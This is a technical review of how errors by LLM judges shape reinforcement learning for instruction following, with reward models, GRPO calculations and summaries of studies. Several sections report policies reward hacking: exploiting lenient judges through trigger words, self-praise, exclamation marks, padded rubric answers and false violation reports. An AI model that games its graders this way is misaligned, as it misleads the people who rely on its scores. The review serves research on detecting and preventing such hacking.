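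There are also reasons to expect the relationship not to hold. A judge may fail on word limits because it cannot count, but counting has no bearing on recognising a playful tone. Training a judge to count better could raise its recall on hard constraints without making it less lenient about tone. The labels can also be wrong, because code that misses a violation marks the response as compliant. If a judge catches that violation, the test counts its correct rejection as an error.

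A judge can also achieve high recall by flagging too many cases, as one did in *PROBE* (2026). It checked whether tool-using AI agents had broken a policy and marked 77% of 207 cases as violations, while people marked 20%. By the published counts, it caught 38 of 42 violations but wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165 cases.

In that study, the researchers used GRPO to train an auditor, a model that tries to draw violations out of the agents. For one policy, which forbids changing records without the user's confirmation, code could check the judge's verdicts during training. The judge's reported violations of this policy rose from 133 to 302 as training went on, but the code confirmed none of them.

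## How missed violations and partial credit change what is learned

"Partial credit" can refer to a fractional reward, which gives partial credit by design even when every verdict is correct, or to a judge's mistake in passing a criterion that is only partly met. Developers can avoid fractional rewards by changing the formula, but lenient passes can raise the reward under any formula.

Suppose a mug description meets four of its five constraints but breaks the ban on mentioning rival products. If the judge catches the violation, the description earns 0.8 under the fractional reward and 0 under the all-or-nothing reward. If the judge misses the violation, the description earns 1 under both.

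Zeng and colleagues argue that "partial-credit noise" lets the policy exploit the judge's errors and keeps it from learning exactly where compliance begins. Their reward is all-or-nothing, so the reward formula cannot be the source of this noise. They don't define the phrase, but they use it right after describing how judges fail to penalize violations when an instruction has several constraints. It must therefore refer to judges passing responses that meet only some of those constraints.

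### What a violation earns on average

Let $f$ be the chance that the judge passes a broken constraint and $m$ the number of constraints. If the judge always passes the constraints that a response does meet, a response that breaks exactly one has these expected rewards:

$$E[R_{\text{all}}] = f \qquad\qquad E[R_{\text{frac}}] = 1 - \frac{1-f}{m}$$

Qwen-3-32B missed about 45% of violations when Zeng and colleagues gave it soft constraints one at a time. The table uses $f = 0.45$ and $m = 5$, and assumes that the judge's errors on different constraints are independent.

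| Constraints broken | All-or-nothing, perfect judge | All-or-nothing, lenient judge | Fractional, perfect judge | Fractional, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With a lenient judge, the all-or-nothing reward gives partial credit on average, even though its formula doesn't include any. Responses with one violation receive an average reward of 0.45, and those with two receive 0.20.

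A fully compliant response earns 0.55 more than one with a single violation under the all-or-nothing reward, but only 0.11 more under the fractional reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the smaller gap doesn't make the fractional reward five times weaker. If a group contains only fully compliant responses and responses that break one constraint, both formulas produce the same advantages.

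The formulas produce different advantages when the group also contains worse responses. Suppose a judge correctly finds that three of eight descriptions meet all five constraints, three break one and two break four. Under the fractional reward, the advantages are +0.87, +0.24 and −1.67, respectively. Training therefore makes the descriptions with one violation more likely, even though the judge caught every violation. The all-or-nothing reward gives the compliant descriptions +1.29 and all the others −0.77. Once the policy stops writing the worst descriptions, those with one violation score below the group's average, and the fractional reward no longer makes them more likely.

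### The cost of strictness

An all-or-nothing reward also magnifies wrong rejections. If the judge passes each met constraint with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all five constraints earns the reward only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). With ten constraints, this falls to 60%. The fractional reward for the same response averages 0.95 however many constraints there are.

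Strictness also leaves many groups without any reward, and these groups provide no learning signal in GRPO. If 5% of a policy's responses comply fully, 66% of groups of eight contain no compliant response, and even a perfect judge scores every response in those groups 0. If the judge rejects 23% of the compliant responses, the share of groups with no reward rises to 73%.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) notes that all-or-nothing rewards are often too sparse. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) tested a remedy, a curriculum that introduces constraints incrementally. Without the curriculum, a model trained directly on instructions with several constraints received sparser rewards and had more trouble learning to follow them.

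*Replay Failures as Successes* also criticizes the fractional reward for "reward ambiguity". In the first mug example, a dry description and an overlong one both earned 0.67, so the reward did not show which constraint the policy should work on. The paper's method takes selected failed responses and deletes the unmet constraints from their instructions, which turns each failure into a success at an easier task. If the judge missed a violation, the broken constraint would stay in the rewritten instruction, and the policy would learn from a response that breaks it.

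### Direct comparisons of the two formulas

Both formulas appear in recent training recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a positive reward only if a response satisfies every item. Its training data include 14,000 prompts, each with two to six constraints checked by Python functions. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) also uses rule checkers, but its reward is the share of constraints satisfied.

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick separately with an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward and an even blend of the two. The scores below are the percentages of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion, as judged by o3-mini. "Carried context" covers instructions from earlier in a conversation.

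| Training reward | Complex single prompts | Carried context | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Blend | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the test is also scored all-or-nothing, which favours that reward. A policy that met more criteria overall without completing more rubrics would show no gain. The blend's average looks like a mistake, because it repeats the blend's score on complex prompts. The blend's three category scores average 52.8, which would put it below the fractional reward rather than between the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards.

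Compared with the starting model, the policy trained on fractional rewards lost 10.9 points on complex prompts but gained 13.4 on carried context, where it beat the all-or-nothing policy by 8 points. If fractional rewards simply taught the policy to meet only most of the criteria, it should have done worse in all three categories. He et al. describe the comparison as preliminary, and some of these differences may be due to chance variation between runs.

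They suggest that all-or-nothing rewards make the policy aim to meet every criterion, and that fractional rewards may be noisier because the judge errs on individual criteria. The suggestion about noise is doubtful, since the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts. Suppose there are five constraints, and the judge passes 95% of those that are met and 45% of those that are violated. The average gap in reward between full compliance and one violation is 0.41 under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.10 under the fractional one. But relative to the typical random variation in each reward, the gaps are 0.90 and 0.86, so the judge's errors make the difference almost equally hard to detect under both.

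*Autorubric* (2026) provides mild evidence that fractional rewards can work. It trained a model on 80% of 402 AdvancedIF prompts, using a normalized rubric score from Gemini 3 Flash as the reward. On IFEval, scores for eight of nine instruction types stayed level or improved, with the largest gain, 4.5 points, on punctuation. But the policy hardly moved from its starting point, so the run is weak evidence about longer training. The evidence for all-or-nothing rewards in instruction following therefore comes mainly from one comparison, which used a test that suits them.

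### Missed violations in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses, three compliant and five non-compliant, and the judge misses two of the violations. With an all-or-nothing reward, the advantages are:

| Responses | Perfect judge | Judge that misses two |
|---|---|---|
| Three compliant | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Two missed violations | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Three caught violations | −0.77 | −1.29 |

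The positive advantages add up to 3.87 in both columns, but with the imperfect judge, two fifths of that total goes to violations it misses. The violations it catches receive a stronger penalty than before. The policy learns to avoid the violations that the judge catches, while the missed violations and the compliant responses both become more common.

As the policy improves, a single missed violation can remove the training signal altogether. If seven of eight responses comply and the judge catches the violation in the eighth, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. If the judge misses it, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

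A very lenient judge often gives every response in a group the same reward. The judge in the earlier precision example passes every compliant response and catches 20% of violations. If 70% of responses comply and all verdicts are independent, it passes all eight responses in 61% of groups. A perfect judge would give equal rewards in only 6% of groups.

### Errors at constant rates

Let $r$ be the correct reward, either 0 or 1, and $t$ the probability that the judge passes a compliant response. If the judge passes every non-compliant response with the same probability $f$, the expected reward is:

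$$E[\text{reward} \mid r] = f + (t - f)\,r$$

Gupta and Joshi give the same relation in different notation. Compliant responses receive more reward on average than violating ones as long as Youden's J, $J = t - f$, is positive. The policy cannot raise its expected reward by breaking a constraint in a different way, since all violations have the same chance of passing. With a fractional reward, the formula still holds if $r$ is the share of constraints met and the rates apply to each constraint.

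*Rate or Fate?* bases its model of GRPO on this assumption. In the model, compliant responses have an average advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than non-compliant ones, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight, the judge passed all the compliant responses and 40% of the violations, so $J$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.48. The difference in average advantage is therefore 1.24, compared with 2.07 for the perfect judge.

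In the model's simplest version, the share of non-compliant responses $v$ changes at each step by roughly

$$\Delta v \approx -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,v^2(1-v)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As long as $J$ is positive, judge errors slow learning without changing where it ends, with $v$ near zero. A $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This result depends on leaving out GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles at a point where some violations remain, and a lower $J$ leaves more of them.

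The researchers tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests. The base model solved about 12.8% of problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with correct rewards, 18.6% with $J$ at 0.7 and 13.4% with $J$ at 0. When $J$ was −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy rewards would eventually match the one with correct rewards.

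Two runs had the same $J$ of 0.3 but opposite errors. Training with a checker that passed 70% of wrong programs and never rejected a right one led to 14.6% accuracy, while training with a checker that rejected 70% of right programs and never passed a wrong one led to 16.0%. The paper relates this difference to its formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster convergence with the checker that never rejected a right program, which did worse.

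The $J/\sigma$ term gives a better explanation. At the base model's accuracy, the lenient checker passes 74% of programs and the strict one only 4%. The strict checker's rewards vary less, so dividing by $\sigma$ gives its few passes more weight. In the experiment's groups of eight, the average difference in advantage is about 0.75 for the strict checker and 0.60 for the lenient one. The lenient checker has the larger difference when more than half of the responses are correct. In this model, missed violations therefore do more harm than wrong rejections when the policy rarely complies, and less when it usually complies.

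*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a checker by one rate for each kind of error, and uses those two rates to derive corrections to the training update. Gupta and Joshi found no comparable theory for errors that depend on the response.

### Errors that depend on the response

A judge's errors may instead follow a pattern. Suppose a judge tends to mistake exclamation marks for playfulness:

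| Description | Share of responses at the start | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Playful | 50% | 85% |
| Dry, with an exclamation mark | 25% | 90% |
| Dry, without one | 25% | 0% |

On average, the judge passes 45% of the dry descriptions, so $J$ is 0.40 and the constant-rate model predicts steady improvement. But dry descriptions with exclamation marks receive the highest reward, even though they violate the instruction. At first, both they and playful descriptions receive more than the average reward of 0.65, so both become more common and compliance appears to improve. Once plain dry descriptions have disappeared, playful ones receive less than the average reward and training makes them rarer. The judge now misses 90% of the remaining dry descriptions, and $J$ has fallen to −0.05 although the judge has not changed.

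Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a checker's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if they also depend on the question or the response. To compare the two, they trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
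|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to near zero |

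A checker that accepts nearly right answers is the closest match to a lenient LLM judge. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, this checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, because the policy had learned to give answers within the tolerated range. Nearly all responses then earned the same reward, and learning stopped. Halving the range, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final accuracy worse. The reward now pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. So a lower miss rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee a better result.

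The outcomes for "Certainly" and "python" differed because of what the policy wrote along with each word. After opening with "Certainly", it mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code-like text and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. Common triggers caused collapse when this value was negative and usually only an early plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded during training. In the mug example, exclamation marks would do less damage if they mostly appeared in playful descriptions.

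Systematic wrong rejections were much less harmful than missed violations. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can avoid wrong rejections by changing its style, but it still has to solve the task to earn the reward. When the checker misses violations, the policy can earn the reward without solving the task.

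These experiments used errors designed by the researchers, and real errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak unit tests that already passed some faulty programs. The share of reward given to faulty programs did not grow during training in any of three model families, and it shrank in one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The gaps in the tests were concentrated in particular tasks, so a policy that found one would gain little elsewhere. By contrast, an LLM judge that scores responses higher for using exclamation marks can make the same mistake on thousands of prompts.

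The constant-rate formula also suggests a way to detect systematic errors during training. If $f$ and $t$ stay fixed, the measured reward can rise only when true compliance rises, and by no more than compliance does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward from a weak judge kept rising after scores from a panel of stronger models stopped improving. Constant error rates cannot easily explain this. With a stronger judge, the reward stayed close to the panel's scores.

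### The noise-injection experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of missed violations by adding random ones. They trained on hard constraints with rule checkers, but with probability $p$ they set the reward to 1 regardless of the checker's result. Performance fell overall as $p$ increased, but there was no drop up to $p$ = 10%, and the IFEval score rose slightly.

This tolerance is unsurprising given the constant-rate formula. If the checker is otherwise perfect, the expected reward is $p + (1-p)r$, so at 10% noise a compliant response still earns 0.9 more than a violation. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that rare errors often preserve the ranking of responses within a group and that random rewards may encourage the policy to explore, but they did not test either explanation separately. The ranking does often change, since in a group with five violations, 10% noise turns at least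 one of them into a pass 41% of the time.

Other experiments show that tolerance of random noise depends on the setup. Gupta and Joshi report that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of whole groups together at rates of up to 15% lowered it by less than 2 points. They also cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, against 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

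The tolerated 10% noise is also far below the miss rate of a typical open judge. Zeng and colleagues' rule checker missed about 19% of violations in their test on IFEval. If it missed the same share in training, adding 10% noise would raise its total miss rate to 27%. Qwen-3-32B missed 79% of soft violations in batches, and matching that rate would require a noise rate $p$ of about 74%.

Random noise may understate the harm from a real judge, even at the same miss rate. With random noise, a dry description that passes once is no more likely than any other to pass again, so the errors partly cancel out over many groups. But a judge that always passes dry descriptions with exclamation marks keeps rewarding the use of exclamation marks. Real judges seem to repeat their mistakes, as the majority-vote test of Qwen-3-32B suggested.

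Some evidence counts against this view. Zeng and colleagues estimated the noise level corresponding to their LLM judge's lower recall, then compared models at matching levels. On IFEval, models trained on soft constraints with the judge scored within half a point of models trained on hard constraints with about 50% added noise. If the judge's errors were much more harmful than random ones, the models trained with the judge should have scored lower. However, IFEval contains only hard constraints, so it would not show whether a policy had learned to write dry descriptions that the judge accepts as playful.

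Random noise can also be harsher than a real judge in one respect, because it rewards an empty or irrelevant response as often as a near miss. Even a lenient judge usually rejects a one-word answer to a request for a chapter. A better test would train two policies on the same prompts with soft constraints, one with the real judge and one with random errors at the judge's measured miss rate. People would then label the results.

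## What happens when a policy is trained on an LLM judge

Training on an LLM judge usually raises a policy's benchmark scores, even if the judge misses most violations. But the reward overstates the improvement, and with a weak judge the overstatement can grow as training goes on.

### Hard, soft and mixed constraints

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on three versions of the VerInstruct data. The first had only hard constraints, scored by code, the second had only soft constraints, judged by Qwen-3-32B, and the third was the original mixture. The table shows each model's average score on five benchmarks, which count an instruction as followed only if the response meets all its constraints.

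| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training beat soft-only training for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. It did not consistently beat mixed training, although the paper's abstract says it did. Mixed training scored higher for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.2-3B and lower for the other two, with differences of at most 0.6 points.

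Three of the five benchmarks (IFEval, Multi-IF and IFBench) contain only hard constraints, which favours hard-only training. On these three, hard-only training beat soft-only training by an average of 2.9 points. On CFBench and FollowBench, which also test soft constraints, its lead shrank to 0.8 points, and mixed training scored 0.6 points higher than hard-only training. Even so, hard-only training raised every model's score on CFBench, so some of what the models learned from word counts and keywords must carry over to other instructions.

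To explain this, Zeng and colleagues measured how much attention the models paid to different parts of a prompt. After hard-only training, attention shifted from the constraints to the task itself, and after soft-only training it shifted the other way. They infer that hard-only training teaches models a general skill that they can apply without attending closely to the constraints. Attention weights are indirect evidence for such a skill, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of it.

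The soft-only policy earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only policy but scored about 2% lower on tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the soft-only policy was exploiting the judge. However, the two rewards came from different scorers, and a more lenient scorer gives higher rewards regardless of what the policy learns. A judge that catches 20% of violations would give an average reward of 0.8 to a policy that never complied. Stronger evidence of exploitation would be a reward that keeps rising while a more reliable score for the same responses does not.

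Judge error is also not the only difference between the runs:

- **Amount of data.** By Zeng and colleagues' count, the soft-only set was about 3.5 times as large as the hard-only one. If both runs lasted the 600 steps listed for training, the policy saw each hard-only prompt correspondingly more often.
- **Constraints per prompt.** VerInstruct averages about 1.4 hard and 4.8 soft constraints per instruction. If the researchers kept each instruction and removed the other type of constraint, the all-or-nothing reward was much easier to earn on hard-only prompts.
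- **Type of constraint.** A policy may learn different things from counting words than from adjusting its tone, even with a perfect judge.

In another experiment, they gradually increased the number of constraints per instruction, separately for hard and soft constraints. In both cases, test scores improved at first and then slipped slightly. Code, not an LLM judge, scored the hard constraints, which suggests that judge error is not the only reason extra constraints can stop helping. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers could train twice on the same hard constraints, scoring one run with code and the other with the judge. The noise-injection runs come closest to this, but the injected errors were random.

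### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a cleaner comparison, because only the judge changed between runs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

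Their main measure is the exploitation rate. It considers only the criteria that the judge has newly credited, meaning that it passes them at the current checkpoint but failed them at the previous one. The rate is the share of these that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k^{(t)} U_k^{(t)}}{\sum_k w_k N_k^{(t)}}$$

Here $N_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, $U_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it, and $w_k$ is its weight in the rubric. The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. Suppose the judge newly credits a mug description with two equally weighted criteria, a playful tone and an appeal to commuters. If the panel unanimously rejects only the playful tone, the exploitation rate is 50%.

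| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited criteria were ones that the whole panel rejected. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel but were no safer. Their exploitation rates in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

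The panel is a stronger reference than the training judges, but it can also be wrong. The paper describes its rates as lower bounds because it counts a violation only when every panel model rejects the criterion. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are right, and the panel agreed with experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. Some of the 15% to 28% found with the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

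The rate can also rise without the judge becoming easier to fool. A policy may learn the easy criteria early, leaving fewer correct new passes to gain while the judge keeps making errors at the same pace. The flat rates with the strong judge count only partly against this explanation, because the policy trained with that judge kept improving for longer.

An outside test suggests that real quality did decline. The researchers tested both medical policies on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, which erased a quarter of its gain but left it well above where it started. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Each result comes from a single training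 run.

Some problems remained even with the strong judge. In the medical run with that judge, the panel compared answers from the trained and untrained models. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

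The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by adding material, much as a policy trained on checkers alone can get one by abandoning the task. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward inclusion, so the higher scores there do not show that the answers improved overall.

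The weak judge made the decline worse. On a 7-point scale, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Missed violations thus seem to add to a problem that even a perfect judge would not fix.

### Adding one known bias to a judge

An ordinary judge has many weaknesses at once, so it is difficult to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a single known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores the response and another checks for an irrelevant feature. If the feature is present, the response earns a bonus:

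$$r = r_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, good wishes to the reader, and praise for the response itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on VerInstruct and on HealthBench, for eight runs in total.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In those six, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The exceptions were good wishes on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features in those settings, so it had little chance to learn from the bonus.

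They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. They did this for 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table compares these dates with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

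| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, hacking started earlier when the odds ratio was higher. One explanation is that the ordinary reward already reinforces a feature that often appears in good responses, and the bonus then speeds this up. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. But there are only six runs, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is, which could also affect the timing.

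Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. Qwen3-4B produced the layout only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage was clearest on IFBench, which checks responses with code. Training on VerInstruct without the added bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked runs ended between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model. On HealthBench, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the hacked runs still ended above 42.8, but the self-praise run fell to 36.1.

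A test with an LLM judge can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored 10.5. The policy trained without the added bias scored 8.5, although it did much better on IFBench.

In these experiments, compliant responses also earn the bonus, so the policy gains by adding the feature even when the response is otherwise correct. A missed violation only lets a non-compliant response earn as much as a compliant one, so an added bonus may influence a policy more strongly than a typical missed violation would.

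### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes writes responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. Their measure, called exposure, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

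Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% of them follow a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, that pattern earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should exploit the more frequent pattern first, even though the judge wrongly accepts the other at a higher rate.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer that had fooled judges in earlier work. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitted any of these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce each pattern at a chosen rate before training it with GRPO. The judge supplied the only reward, while a separate rule-based checker tracked whether the answers were correct.

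The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in 6 runs, and the pattern's frequency alone in 2. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions in advance, and the ones based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

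A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. A judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted the worthless answers more often than one with 93.3% accuracy. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, a worthless answer that is accepted is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

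Exposure leaves out one condition that matters for lenient judges. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge passes it more often than the policy's other responses. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that includes this condition, where $q$ is the judge's average pass rate:

$$\frac{p\,(f-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This score was slightly better at separating the patterns that the policy exploited from those it did not. Suppose a judge passes 94% of all mug descriptions and 80% of the dry ones. Dry descriptions receive many undeserved rewards, but they pass less often than average, so training should still make them rarer. A kind of dry description that the judge passes 99% of the time would become more common.

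The condition also explains why a prediction made before training holds only for a limited time. As one pattern spreads, the average pass rate changes. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the one the policy exploited first.

The study used one small policy, and its patterns were answers with no mathematical content rather than near misses. The method also works only for patterns the developer already knows about. But violations of soft constraints are common in ordinary responses, so a developer could measure how often they occur and how often the judge passes them without training the policy to produce them.

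### Why recall can change during training

Developers normally measure a judge's violation recall on responses from the untrained policy. Training then changes the responses, so recall can change even if the judge does not. Overall recall is a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_k s_k R_k$$

$R_k$ is the judge's recall on one kind of violation, and $s_k$ is that kind's share of all violations. Suppose half the violations of the playful tone are obvious, such as a description that reads like a safety notice, and half are subtle, such as flat advertising copy. If the judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, its recall is 55%. Training penalises the obvious ones more often, so they become rarer. Once nine in ten of the remaining violations are subtle, the judge's recall falls to 27%.

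The judge's recall can fall even if the policy doesn't search for loopholes, because training removes the violations that the judge catches. A policy that finds a loophole can lower recall much further. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker that tolerated nearly right answers ended up accepting almost every wrong one.

The judge's recall does not necessarily fall during training. A policy that learns to write playfully may also produce flat advertising copy less often, even though the judge rarely penalises such copy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of reward that went to faulty programs did not grow during training.

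For rubric judges, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that wrong passes became more common under the weak judge, while the mix of error types hardly changed. Both that mix and the exploitation rate leave out the violations that the judge caught, so they can't show whether recall fell. Measuring the change in recall would require human labels for responses from several stages of training, including those that the judge rejected. That paper's human labels covered responses from older GPT-4 models, and those collected by Zeng and colleagues covered responses from the untrained policy.

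### When false alarms earn the reward

*PROBE* rewards the opposite verdict. The auditor plays a customer of a flight-booking assistant and is rewarded when a checker or judge reports that the assistant broke a rule, so it gets reward for false alarms but none for violations that go undetected.

The over-strict judge in that study had a recall of 90%, but only 24% of its reports were correct. A developer who needed a judge for instruction following might welcome such high recall, but in this study the judge gave the auditor many undeserved rewards.

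The worst case was the rule that the customer must confirm any change to a booking. The judge's reports of violations of this rule more than doubled during GRPO training, but code checks confirmed none of them. Code can miss violations that depend on meaning, but none of the judge's reports of this violation matched the human labels either.

The researchers saw no such rise with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of the best and worst attempts in each group. DPO uses only the order of the rewards, while GRPO also uses their size, which may explain the difference. But the researchers evaluated only one trained model for each method, so the difference could also be due to chance.

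The false alarms had a limited effect on the final result. The judge covered only 4 of the 20 rules, and code checked the rest. When the researchers rescored everything with code, the share of rules that the best auditors got the assistant to break fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

### Evidence that judge rewards work

The most independent evidence in favour of judge rewards comes from the soft-only runs by Zeng and colleagues. Their judge caught only about a fifth of violations in batches, and the training included no hard constraints. Yet the scores of all four models rose, by about 0.5 to 5.4 points on IFEval and 0.6 to 3.8 on Multi-IF. Both benchmarks are checked by code, so the judge's leniency cannot have inflated these scores. Results on IFBench were mixed, with gains for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and losses for the two Qwen2.5 models.

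These gains fit the constant-rate model in *Rate or Fate?*, in which a policy improves as long as the judge's Youden's J is positive.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report larger gains with a better judge and more detailed rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. GPT-5-mini judged each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On held-out prompts from the same collection, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large that did not have this training.

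The policy also improved on two benchmarks from other research groups, which use their own LLM judges. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Benchmark and category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single prompts | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
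| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |

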